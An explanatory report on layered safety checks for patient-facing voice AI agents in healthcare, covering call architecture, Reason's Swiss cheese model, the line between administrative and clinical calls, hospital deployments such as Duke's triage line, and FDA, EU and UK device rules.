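# Layered safety in patient-facing voice AI for healthcare

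## What is a patient-facing voice agent, and what are safety layers?

A patient-facing voice agent is software that talks with patients, usually by phone, and can carry out tasks such as booking an appointment. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use these agents to make and answer calls about appointments, bills, refill requests, symptoms and recovery from surgery. Newer agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which composes replies during the call instead of playing back prewritten lines. A safety layer is any separate check, human or automatic, meant to prevent, catch or limit errors elsewhere in the system.

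Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, set out the usual case for the technology. Health systems are short of clinicians and other staff while administrative work keeps growing. Voice agents could take over billing questions, insurance checks, reminders and rescheduling. They could also call whole populations about cancer screening or vaccination, or check on elderly patients during a heat wave, which few clinics have the staff to do. The article is an opinion piece, and for safety it relies on an evaluation of more than 307,000 simulated patient interactions, which they note was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They rank administrative work as low risk, outreach and reminders as moderate, and medical advice and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where) as high. They expect many clinicians to hesitate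 over anything beyond administration until large prospective studies or randomised trials show better outcomes, or at least no harm.

### From keypad menus to generated speech

Telephone automation in healthcare is decades old. It began with the touch-tone menu, or interactive voice response. *Interactive voice response technology for symptom monitoring* (Lieberman and Naylor, 2012) reviews its use for patients with chronic pain. The system plays a recorded question, and the key the caller presses determines the next recording. One advantage is that every caller hears the same wording. In several studies, people also admitted to more drinking and drug use on the keypad than to a live interviewer. But a caller who does not understand a question can only hear it again. The cancer information line in *Implementation of an Interactive Voice Response System for Cancer Awareness in Uganda* used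 only the keypad, because no speech recognition software was readily available for the country's many languages. Callers with their own questions could leave a voicemail.

In rule-based dialogue, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, and fixed rules choose the next line from a prepared set. The strictest version leads the caller through predefined steps. *An intention-oriented multi-agent dialogue system for patient-centered decision-making* reports that this version has a low error rate but fails on any input outside the expected range. The British company Ufonia makes one rule-based system, Dora, which is currently used for follow-up calls after cataract surgery. Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Ufonia, describe how it works in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. In England's National Health Service,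 Dora asks patients about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. A deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input, then produces a summary and a recommendation of "Pass" or "Fail" for a clinician to review.

In a generative agent, a language model writes the replies. Touch-tone menus play only prewritten messages, and rule-based dialogue systems use prepared sentences with perhaps a name or date filled in, so a hospital can read everything patients might hear before the first call. A hospital can't do this with a generative agent because its replies aren't written in advance. The agent can answer questions its designers never thought of, but it can also answer them wrongly while sounding fluent and confident.

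Designers can also combine the two. In a planned ten-language trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, a language model will run Dora's conversations, while the existing deterministic step will still decide between Pass and Fail and a clinician will still review the result.

### One turn of a call

Suppose a patient calls a surgical clinic and says, "Can I move Tuesday's check-up to Thursday? My calf's swollen and I'd rather not drive." In a cascade, the design most current engineering literature describes, several programs handle the remark in sequence.

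A voice agent first receives the caller's audio, which is poor quality over the telephone. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on audio in the standard telephone format, 8,000 samples a second in slices of 20 milliseconds. The agents negotiated freight rates with a caller simulated by recordings, without a real phone network. The study isn't medical, but it is useful here because it measured delay from the listener's end of the line rather than by the software's own clock.

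Next, the software has to detect that the caller has finished speaking. A voice activity detector separates speech from silence, and a second detector may judge whether the sentence sounds complete. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce tutorial whose worked example is a hospital receptionist, uses a wait of 700 milliseconds of silence. A shorter wait would interrupt patients who pause to remember the name of a tablet, but a longer one would delay every reply. Neither detector is very good yet. In the freight study, one framework, LiveKit, wrongly judged that the caller was still mid-sentence in 31% of its responses and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds before replying. With default settings, both cascades also stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh" that the caller spoke over them. In 5 of 30 such calls, an "ok" of this kind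 was recorded as agreement to a price.

Meanwhile, speech recognition produces a running transcript and sends the final version to the language model when the caller's turn ends. From then on, a cascade has only text, so if the transcript has "Tuesday" where the caller said "Thursday", every later step works from "Tuesday".

The language model receives the transcript, the conversation so far, its standing instructions and a list of tools. It outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to act in another system. Qiu and colleagues give their receptionist five tools, which check availability, schedule appointments, cancel appointments, look up patients and look up doctors. Ordinary software executes each request and returns the result, and the model runs again. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes the order: the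 transcript is finalized, the model picks a tool in a first pass, the tool runs, the model writes the reply in a second pass, and the reply is spoken. Moving a check-up from Tuesday to Thursday may take several rounds, one to look for a free slot, one to book it and one to cancel the old appointment. Tool calls deserve more caution than speech, since a wrong one can cancel a real appointment even if the patient notices nothing odd.

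Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound one sentence at a time. A buffer collects the model's words until a sentence is complete, then sends that sentence for synthesis while the model is still writing the next. The buffer must not treat the period in "Dr." as the end of a sentence.

All this takes longer than developers' figures tend to suggest. Qiu and colleagues report 755 milliseconds to the first sound, but that is the sum of 296 for the model, 143 for the sentence buffer and 316 for synthesis. It doesn't include speech recognition or the 700 milliseconds of silence. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the listener's wait and found medians of about 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and a tool call added roughly one second. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds.

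Some newer agents replace the chain with a single speech model that takes in audio and produces audio. Their speech is more fluid, but they produce no written reply that another program could check before the caller hears the answer.

An agent with a complete chain can still get a call wrong. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 simulated scenarios of office work, some from healthcare personnel departments but none with patients. A call passed on accuracy only if the database ended in exactly the right state, the agent's statements agreed with policy and the tool results, and the codes, dates and amounts were correct in the audio. A second score covered timing, brevity and progress. No agent passed more than half of its calls on both scores. The tests date from spring 2026 and newer models may do better, but a clinic that buys an agent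 should plan for regular errors.

### Several imperfect barriers

Patient safety already had a theory for work in which errors are certain to happen. Its best-known statement is *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short *BMJ* article by the psychologist James Reason. He argued against the "person approach", which blames the nurse or surgeon who slipped. He preferred to assume that people will err and to ask why the defences failed. Hospitals and power plants have many defences, including engineered ones, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and ones that depend on people or procedures. Each has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices happen to line up.

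Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and mistakes by people in direct contact with the patient. Latent conditions are earlier decisions by designers and managers that have no effect until something triggers them. For a voice agent, the nearest equivalent of an active failure is a wrong sentence in a live call. A latent condition might be a silence threshold that is too short for elderly callers, or a callback list that nobody reads at weekends.

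The idea took about a decade to reach this form. *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) gives part of the credit to John Wreathall, who influenced Reason directly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) points out that the 1990 drawing ended in an accident, while by 1997 the arrow ended in human loss. A measure that only reduces the consequences of an error is therefore also a slice of cheese, though only 14 of the 85 quality and safety professionals who told Perneger they knew the model well read it that way. Including such measures matters for telephone calls, where several of the available layers act only after something has gone wrong.

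A weakness of the metaphor that matters even more here is that the slices look independent. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's patient safety agency, warns that they often are not. In its example of surgery on the wrong side of the body, haste in an emergency defeats three safeguards at once: the X-ray technician mislabels the film, the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room, and the patient is unconscious and cannot confirm anything.

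The arithmetic is simple. Take three checks, each of which misses one error in ten. The chance that an error gets past all three is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

If three checks each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But suppose all three rely on the same transcript, and speech recognition has dropped the word "swollen". A keyword rule, a second language model and a nurse who reads only the summary will all miss it. For errors like this, the second and third factors are close to 1, so the combined miss rate is near one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

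Hippocratic AI, a company that sells voice agents to health systems, argues in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) that safety in healthcare cannot rest on a single language model and needs independent checks. The company is describing its own product, though Reason's argument supports a similar conclusion. The main question about any such design is how independent its checks are.

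Seven safety layers recur in systems that talk to patients. The table applies each one to the caller with the swollen calf. Disclosure means telling callers that they are talking to software, escalation means passing a call or a finding to a person, and read-back means repeating a critical item to the caller for confirmation.

| Layer | When it acts | In the call about the check-up |
|---|---|---|
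| Limits on tasks | Before any call | The agent has tools for booking and none for changing a prescription |
| Disclosure | First seconds | The opening line tells the patient that this is an automated agent |
| Speech checks | During the call | A read-back of "Thursday" gives the patient a chance to correct it |
| Automatic checks on replies and actions | Before a sentence or tool call goes out | A fixed rule blocks a booking outside clinic hours; another blocks advice about the leg |
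| Escalation | At once, or within a set time | Swelling after surgery sends the call to a nurse |
| Clinician review | After the call, before anyone acts on its findings | The nurse reads the report and decides whether the patient should come in today |
| Audit | Days or weeks later | Staff go through stored calls and look for symptoms that the agent passed over |

### Where people come in

Some of these layers are people, who can be more or less closely involved in each call. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that tests no system, defines three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether to use it, as when a doctor edits an AI-drafted answer to a patient's message before sending it. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, and staff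 watch over it and can step in. The paper uses this term for review of flagged or selected cases soon after the event, while other writers also use it for live monitoring. In an automated set-up, the system handles routine work at scale and passes on cases that meet preset escalation criteria. People still have to deal with those cases, and Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring that remaining work. They do not treat the three arrangements as stages to progress through, and write that review of each output may remain the right arrangement permanently for many uses.

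That arrangement can't work for the spoken part of a live call, because the first sentence of a reply is already playing while the model writes the second. If a nurse took five seconds to read and approve a sentence, the silence before even a one-sentence answer would triple, from about two and a half seconds to seven and a half, and many callers would start talking again or hang up. Each call would also need its own nurse, and the shortage of nurses was a large part of the reason for buying the agent. Poursoltan and colleagues say more cautiously that reviewing every output before delivery may not be feasible, because no clinical team member is present in each conversation.

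A person can approve anything that can wait. Dora's conversations run without prior approval, but its Pass or Fail result is only a recommendation until a clinician has reviewed it. Refill requests and dose changes can also wait for approval.

Such review has its own weaknesses. A clinician who changes nothing may have found nothing wrong, or may not have looked closely. Reviewers also make mistakes. In one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, on extracting quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors. Review also happens after the patient has heard what the agent said. If the agent has told the patient that a swollen calf is normal, the nurse who reads the report the next morning has to call back, and the patient may not answer.

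## Which calls are administrative, which are clinical, and who draws the line?

A clinic that installs a voice agent has to decide which calls the agent may finish alone. Many hospitals start with the rule that the agent does administrative work and staff do anything clinical. This rule works well for calls about forgotten passwords but badly for calls about appointments.

The table grades nine common tasks, roughly in the order of risk that Adams and colleagues suggest. The errors in it are plausible examples, not counts of real incidents.

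| Task | Worst plausible error | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal password | A stranger gets into the patient's record | Staff can close the account, but the stranger has already read it | The patient, if the portal sends an alert |
| Billing | The agent overstates a debt, and the patient puts off care to save money | The clinic can correct the bill but not the delay | The patient or billing staff, once a statement arrives |
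| Scheduling | A patient with an urgent problem gets a date weeks away | Yes, if someone spots it before the illness advances | Often nobody until the appointment |
| Refill request | The agent loses the request, and the patient runs out of an epilepsy drug | Yes, until the patient misses doses | Only the patient |
| Symptom intake | The summary for the nurse leaves out chest pain | Yes, if the nurse calls back in time | Perhaps nobody, since the summary looks complete |
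| Reading out results | The agent tells a patient that an abnormal result is normal | Yes, if a clinician follows up | The clinician who ordered the test |
| Triage | The agent rates an emergency as routine | Often not | The patient or family, when the patient gets worse |
| Advice | The agent suggests a painkiller that is dangerous with the patient's blood thinner | Only before the patient takes it | Whoever reviews the call, if anyone does |
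| Dosing | The patient hears ten times the right dose of insulin | Only with emergency treatment, and not always | The patient or family, once blood sugar falls |

The errors mostly get worse further down the table, but the last column matters at least as much. A patient whose new password doesn't work will call back within minutes, so staff learn of the fault and can fix it. But if a patient is wrongly told that a fever can wait until Monday, they have no reason to call back, and the recording sounds like any other successful call. If they later go to an emergency department, the doctors there may never learn about the call.

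### Why the label isn't enough

Suppose two patients ask for the next free dermatology appointment, one for a yearly skin check and the other because a mole has started to bleed. The wait is six weeks, and the agent books both patients with the same tool call. For the second patient, the agent has in effect decided that a possible melanoma can wait that long, which is a triage decision even though the call log will record it as scheduling.

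Booking an appointment can take medical judgement. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes how Duke's cancer centre schedules newly diagnosed patients. Someone has to review the patient's chart to choose the right provider and a suitable time window, which is slow when cases are complex. Duke built an AI tool that reviews the chart for its schedulers. An agent with access only to the calendar can't do this job safely.

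Refills have the same problem. Refilling a common painkiller is routine for most callers but not for one whose kidneys are failing. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark from Amazon for patient-facing agents, therefore evaluates an agent's choice of action given the patient's health record, including other illnesses and drugs, as well as how the agent carries out the action. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks didn't test clinical reasoning and tool calls together over a long conversation.

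Real callers also mix the two kinds of content. *Uptake, utility and resource requirements of a genetic counselling telephone helpline* counted 324 calls from breast cancer patients having genetic tests. The researchers classed 274 calls (84.6%) as administrative and 50 as clinical, meaning that a genetics professional had to handle at least part of the call. But 17 of those 50 also contained an administrative matter, such as a question about progress, so about a third of the calls that needed a professional could have begun as something a booking agent would accept. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because this was one helpline for one kind of test. Still, an agent has to class a call after a sentence or two, whereas the researchers could use everything the caller had said.

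Hospital managers draw the line between administrative and clinical calls in advance, when they choose the agent's topics and tools. The agent then applies that line during every call, when it decides whether a remark is a symptom. Managers can inspect their own choices on paper, but the agent's decisions depend on what it hears and understands. A mistake there can lead it to handle a clinical call as an administrative one without anybody having approved that.

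### An agent for a few tasks, or one for everything

A narrow agent does a short list of tasks and passes everything else to staff. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) includes the instructions for one such agent, which may only create, update, cancel or look up appointments. CareConnect, the scheduling agent in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026), adds a deterministic check before the language model, and the model does not answer any request that the check classes as safety-critical. In 680 synthetic scenarios, CareConnect completed 91.8% of tasks and complied with its safety requirements in 96.0%. Its developers say it would need clinical validation and studies with patients before real use.

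In cancer clinics, a phone agent called Kathy takes calls at busy times, such as Monday mornings, when callers would otherwise reach voicemail or give up. It checks the caller's identity, asks what the call is about and writes a ticket for staff. AJMC (2026) describes a live demonstration in which the caller mentioned vomiting and the agent immediately handed the call to a nurse.

The best argument for narrow agents is that a hospital can list what they do. Testers can try thousands of variations on four booking actions, but they can't list every medical question a patient might ask. An agent with no tool for changing prescriptions can't change one, even if a caller talks it into trying. Staff also know which work is still theirs, so they are less likely to leave a refill request unanswered on the assumption that the software handled it.

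Transferred callers may have to wait and explain everything again, though, and some hang up. At Catholic Health, a Long Island health system, callers to the patient portal help desk used to wait 30 to 60 seconds for a person, and 10% abandoned the call, according to a conference report in Becker's Hospital Review. Most of those callers needed help with passwords. Someone with a symptom might wait longer, or might decide the symptom wasn't important after all. At night there may be nobody to transfer the call to.

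A narrow agent also has to recognise what it isn't allowed to handle. A patient who is vomiting may say that she can't keep anything down, which is harder to catch than the word "vomiting". *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, describes a trial with 2,164 analysed outpatients in which one group spoke mainly to an audio chatbot. When the software detected that an answer was uncertain, a nurse reviewed it at once. The detector missed 6 of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. Checking a chatbot's answers isn't quite the same as recognising a symptom, but a narrow agent depends on detection in a similar way.

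Hippocratic AI rejects the division between administrative and clinical calls. In April, the company announced AI Front Door as a single agent for every topic (Hippocratic AI, 2026). A patient can book an appointment, ask about laboratory results, dispute a bill and go over care instructions in one conversation, without a transfer. The agent remembers earlier calls and can continue by text or in an app. The company says 31 language models work together behind it. Vishal Parikh, its chief product officer, argues that every call, even one about a password, is a chance to engage the patient, and that most systems waste that chance on transfers, hold times and callbacks.

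This argument is better than it may sound in a press release. A narrow agent has to split the mixed calls on the genetics helpline in two. An agent built only for booking may not know that a tight calf after surgery could be a blood clot, while one built for clinical conversations could ask whether the leg is warm or the patient is short of breath. If the biggest danger is an unrecognised symptom, giving the first agent the patient speaks to more medical knowledge should help.

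The evidence for AI Front Door is much weaker than the argument for it. Hippocratic AI reports more than 180 million patient interactions, 99.90% correct clinical advice and 0.00% severe harm events, but these are its own figures and cover its products in general. In the announcement, the company doesn't say how many of those interactions a clinician checked or how it defines severe harm. A rate that rounds to 0.00% can be anything below 0.005%, which for 180 million interactions means up to almost 9,000 severe harm events. There is no reason to think that many occurred, but the published percentage can't rule it out. An accuracy of 99.90% would also mean one wrong piece of advice in a thousand, which is a lot for an agent that answers medical questions all day.

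Hospitals are buying AI Front Door anyway, and Hippocratic AI names WellSpan Health and Cincinnati Children's as its first partners for the product. *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WellSpan extended its use of the company's voice agents across inpatient and outpatient care in July. The extension is evidence that WellSpan was satisfied enough to continue, but only weak evidence of safety, because customers are least likely to notice the errors at the bottom of the table.

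There are options between these two designs, because an agent can recognise more than it is allowed to act on. It could know enough medicine to ask a good follow-up question about a swollen calf and still leave the decision to a nurse. TriageLogic, which sells nurse triage services, has built something close to this. Its software follows a clinical script to collect symptoms and history and can guide non-urgent patients towards home care or an appointment, while a nurse reviews and finalises every case. TriageLogic (2026) reports that in early deployments more than 65% of patients completed their request in the automated part. The scoping review found the same division of authority in all four patient-facing systems that hospitals were using live or testing prospectively. The AI handled reception, information gathering, communication or paperwork, and nurses or physicians made the clinical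 decisions.

That division seems the safest of the three on current evidence. It is somewhat slower than what Hippocratic AI promises, and it works only if enough nurses are available to read what the agent sends.

### How scope grows

An agent built for a narrow purpose usually takes on more tasks over time. Cedar, a patient billing company, launched its agent Kora in April 2025 to automate 30% of incoming billing calls. By June 2026, Cedar (2026) reported nearly 400,000 calls and a longer list of tasks, including explaining bills, recording new insurance details and calling patients who owe money. These are all still billing tasks, but calling patients to collect a balance is different from answering their questions about it, because a patient who gets a collection call during treatment may start to worry about what the next visit will cost.

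Other agents take on clinical tasks over time. Ellipsis Health announced a partnership to add Clearstep's triage protocols to its voice agent, Sage. The protocols may well make Sage better at recognising urgent symptoms. But a hospital that approved an agent for intake has not approved it for triage, and software updates make it easy to add triage without a new decision.

Teams may wrongly use an agent's success at one task to justify giving it another. A month of successful password resets shows that the agent can understand callers and use a tool correctly, but it gives very little evidence that the agent would notice if a patient asking for an earlier refill were taking twice the prescribed dose. Each new task needs its own test that accounts for the worst error the agent could make in that task.

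### Where three health organisations started

Several hospital executives told Becker's Hospital Review that they had expanded AI agents first in administration. AI agents in Intermountain Health's call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said his hospitals had started where they could "accommodate a reasonable error tolerance", and that high-stakes clinical work was still "in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona had gone further, with agents that follow up with patients after discharge and prepare others for surgery, but it was not yet extending them beyond the departments that had tried them.

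**Catholic Health** began with about the safest calls it had, requests to reset passwords and recover usernames for the patient portal, MyChart. Only 20% of its patients had activated their accounts, and about 5,000 people a month called the portal's help desk, at a cost of $10 a call. Catholic Health worked with the vendor Notable to have an AI agent handle the password and username requests. The target was for the agent to complete 30% of calls without staff, a measure called containment. The agent contained 54% on the first day and later 64%.

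Allyson Collins, who runs digital strategy there, reported savings of $60,000 in two months and a projected $360,000 a year, at a session she shared with Notable's chief medical officer. If the agent completes 60% of 5,000 calls and each saves the full $10, the saving is $30,000 a month, which matches both figures. This suggests that they leave out the cost of the agent. Containment is also ambiguous, which matters more for later tasks. Depending on how a call centre counts, a caller who gives up without speaking to a person can look the same as one who got help.

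Catholic Health next moved to two-way texting about referrals, now in more than 50 specialties, and then to incoming calls about access to care, which number about 600,000 a year. The first uses on these calls are identity checks, triage and routing. This is a much bigger step than the earlier ones, though the organisation presents it as the next in a sequence. A misrouted call can leave a sick patient in the scheduling queue, whereas a wrong answer at the help desk leaves someone locked out of a website.

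**Amazon** followed a similar path with Connect Health, which its cloud division AWS sells to hospitals. The product launched earlier in 2026 with identity checks, note-taking and coding tools, and a preview version of appointment management. In November, AWS let the agents handle several requests in one call, such as an appointment, a refill request and a question about parking (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). Naji Shafi, who directs healthcare AI at AWS, says hospitals describe up to 60% of their calls as routine, and he counts refills among them.

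AWS says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers who have an urgent concern, become frustrated or ask for a person. It also uses deterministic rules for situations that need a human. The agents therefore handle a wide range of administrative tasks but little clinical work. This partly answers Hippocratic AI's complaint about transfers, because a caller with several requests no longer needs a different department for each one.

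The results so far come from AWS and concern time saved. At UC San Diego Health, the product cut about one minute from calls that averaged four. AWS equates this to 630 staff hours a week, which implies roughly 38,000 calls. Temple Health in Philadelphia used the agent to verify patients from June and now plans to add prescription management, portal passwords and general information. Shafi advises hospitals to "start narrow and prove it out, have measurable goals, and then expand". This is sensible advice, but thousands of identity checks a week are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle prescriptions.

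**Duke Cancer Institute** put its agent closest to clinical work, on the nurse triage line that patients call about side effects as well as appointments. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in a pilot, and that Duke began extending the agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations in December 2026. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) gives the fall as 75% to 26%, names the agent as Sage, from Ellipsis Health, and gives a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

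Out of every 100 calls, 49 fewer went straight to a nurse. Many were probably requests to move an appointment, and sending those elsewhere leaves nurses more time for patients who are ill. Others may have reached a nurse later, after the agent had taken down the details. More worryingly, a few may have been urgent and gone to the wrong place. Yesil, a physician, warns that fewer calls to nurses don't show that decisions have become safer. He gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. He doesn't say how many urgent calls, if any, the agent misrouted.

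Duke does have a demanding process for AI in general. *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* describes reviews of clinical value, safety and fairness, and says a tool must be shown to work on Duke's own patient data. For the triage line, the most useful evidence would come from nurses listening to a sample of the calls that no longer reach them directly. Those results would need to be compared with the old system's, since human triage isn't perfect either. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* notes that the share of appropriate decisions by triage nurses varies widely between services. If Sage missed one urgent call in a hundred and the old system had missed three, the expansion would be good for patients. The published two-thirds figure doesn't show which system misses more urgent calls.

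### Where device law draws the line

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which is broadly a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition in 2016, and two of the exclusions matter for voice agents.

FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, quotes the statute on administrative support, which lists billing information, appointment schedules, admissions and benefit eligibility, among other things. An agent that handles passwords or billing fits easily. The list doesn't mention refill requests or symptom intake. The guide also has developers start over for each additional function in a product, so an agent that books appointments and gives medical advice doesn't become administrative software just because most of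 its calls are bookings.

The other covers decision support for health professionals. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions, which in outline are:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or from accepted clinical sources.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional see the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not simply trust it.

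A voice agent that gives its recommendation to patients fails the third condition. An archived version of FDA's *Step 6* says that functions intended for patients or caregivers don't meet the exclusion. FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance mainly benefits software for professionals. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), FDA will relax enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommended diagnosis or treatment. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the new text is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) leaves the existing policies in place for software that advises patients.

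For some software that meets the definition of a device, FDA says it does not at present intend to enforce the requirements, including clearance before sale. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) includes in this group software that takes a user through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends a suitable type of healthcare facility. A simple telephone triage script could resemble that software. It's much less clear that the policy would cover a generative agent that discusses any symptom in open conversation and tells the patient what to do.

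For the patient with the swollen calf, an agent that only moves the check-up to Thursday is probably administrative software. If it also asks about the leg and suggests an urgency level to a nurse, who can see the answers and the reasoning, it may qualify as decision support. If it tells the patient directly that the swelling can wait, neither exclusion applies, and the maker has to show that the function isn't a device, find an enforcement policy that covers it, or meet the device requirements.

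European Union law starts from the medical purpose the manufacturer states for its software, and has no equivalent of the American exclusion for professionals' decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that only handles appointments or bills has no medical purpose and isn't a device. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, whether a nurse or a patient receives the information. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the manufacturer before sale. The agent that suggests an urgency level to a nurse might therefore fall outside device rules in the United States but need an independent assessment in the European Union.

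Great Britain also looks at the stated medical purpose, but its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow an older European directive that classifies software less strictly. Much stand-alone medical software falls into class I, so the manufacturer declares conformity itself and registers the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The government said in 2022 that it planned to move some of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

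In all three systems, classification begins with the purpose the manufacturer states for its product. This works better for software with fixed outputs than for a language model. An agent sold purely for booking can still tell a patient that a swollen calf is normal after surgery. That is medical advice, but one such sentence probably wouldn't make the product a medical device.

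## How do the safety layers work during a call?

An agent that only books appointments will still take calls from people who are ill. Hippocratic AI's *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that callers mention at least one symptom in 2.74% of the company's scheduling calls, or about one in 36. Most of these symptoms will be minor, but the safety layers have to identify the few serious ones before the call ends.

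### One call, layer by layer

Suppose Ruth, who is 67, rings her clinic and says, "I need to move Friday's appointment with Dr Osei. My chest's been tight since last night and I don't fancy the bus." The table shows how a hypothetical voice agent with a full set of safety layers would handle her remark, with the layers listed roughly in the order they act.

| Layer | What it works from | What it checks | What it can stop |
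|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Ruth's voice | Whether each word is clear enough to use | An unclear remark, by having the agent ask again |
| Fixed symptom rule | The transcript | Whether listed words such as "chest" and "tight" appear together | Any reply from the language model; the call goes to a nurse |
| Specialist models | The transcript and Ruth's record | Whether the symptom is urgent for this patient | The booking, until Ruth has answered a question about her chest |
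| Reply check | The transcript and the drafted reply | Whether the draft is false or could cause harm | The draft, before speech synthesis |
| Tool-call check | The proposed booking, the calendar and the result of the identity check | Whether the clinic's rules allow the action and the details are valid | The booking |
| Confirmation check | The calendar after the booking | Whether the new appointment exists | The sentence "You're all set for Tuesday" |
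| Nurse | The transferred call and a summary | What Ruth needs | Everything the agent was about to do |

In the best case, most of these layers never run. The fixed rule finds "chest" and "tight" in one sentence, and the system puts the appointment on hold. Without any text from the language model, it uses a prepared line to tell Ruth that a nurse is joining the call.

But suppose Ruth had said, "I feel like someone's sitting on me." No word in that sentence is on the list, so it goes to the language model, which drafts, "Sorry to hear that. I can offer you Tuesday at 10." A specialist model may still identify Ruth's words as a classic description of a heart attack. If it doesn't, the reply check passes the draft because it makes no medical claim, the tool-call check passes the booking because the slot is free and the date is valid, and the confirmation check finds the booking in the calendar.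 All three checks have worked as designed, yet Ruth has been booked for Tuesday when she may be having a heart attack.

The later layers are good at finding wrong statements and actions but much worse at finding questions the agent should have asked but didn't, so a symptom like Ruth's needs to be caught early.

### Rules that act before the language model

The simplest protection is to check each message against a fixed list of emergencies before the language model runs. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Healink, which answers patients' written questions after treatment. Its first component, a router, sorts every message into one of four groups. Messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) or suicidal thoughts go straight to a clinician. Empty, irrelevant or malicious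 messages end the session. Requests about appointments or bills go to non-clinical handlers, and the remaining routine follow-up questions go to the language model.

Ruth's sentence fits two of these groups because she wants to move an appointment and has a chest symptom. The design protects her only if the emergency group takes priority. An agent that sorted calls by the caller's request would send her to scheduling.

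Doctors can read a fixed list of emergency triggers and argue about each entry before the first call. During a call, checking a message against the list takes a few milliseconds, and callers can't change the result by arguing. Guan and colleagues hard-coded the triggers so that they don't depend on how the language model interprets a message.

Callers' wording can cause a keyword rule to miss emergencies or raise false alarms. Many people having heart attacks never use the word "pain", and others say "no pain, just a tightness", which a crude rule might either flag or ignore. It might also flag a caller who mentions her husband's chest pain last year. A longer keyword list will catch more real emergencies, but it will also send more healthy callers to the nurse.

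Healink's second fixed rule acts after the language model. It compares the answer with the patient's prescription record and blocks any answer that discusses a drug the patient doesn't take. Guan and colleagues describe this as a deterministic safety guarantee, and they found that removing it worsened answers more than removing any other single component. But the rule, as they describe it, would also block some warnings that patients need. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen, she needs to hear that she shouldn't, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Ibuprofen isn't on her record, so the rule would block that warning every time.

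The researchers tested Healink only in text, using 400 real follow-up questions from patients in six specialties in China who already had a diagnosis and a prescription. The language model GPT-4-turbo scored how much of the physician's original reply each answer covered. With DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 as its language model, Healink scored 7.33 out of 10, against 5.87 for the same model without the added components. In 85 cases, 16 physicians also scored answers without knowing who or what had written them. The best version of Healink got 4.93 out of 6 and the original physicians' replies got 4.33, mostly because those physicians, who handled 40 to 60 such questions a shift, had left things out.

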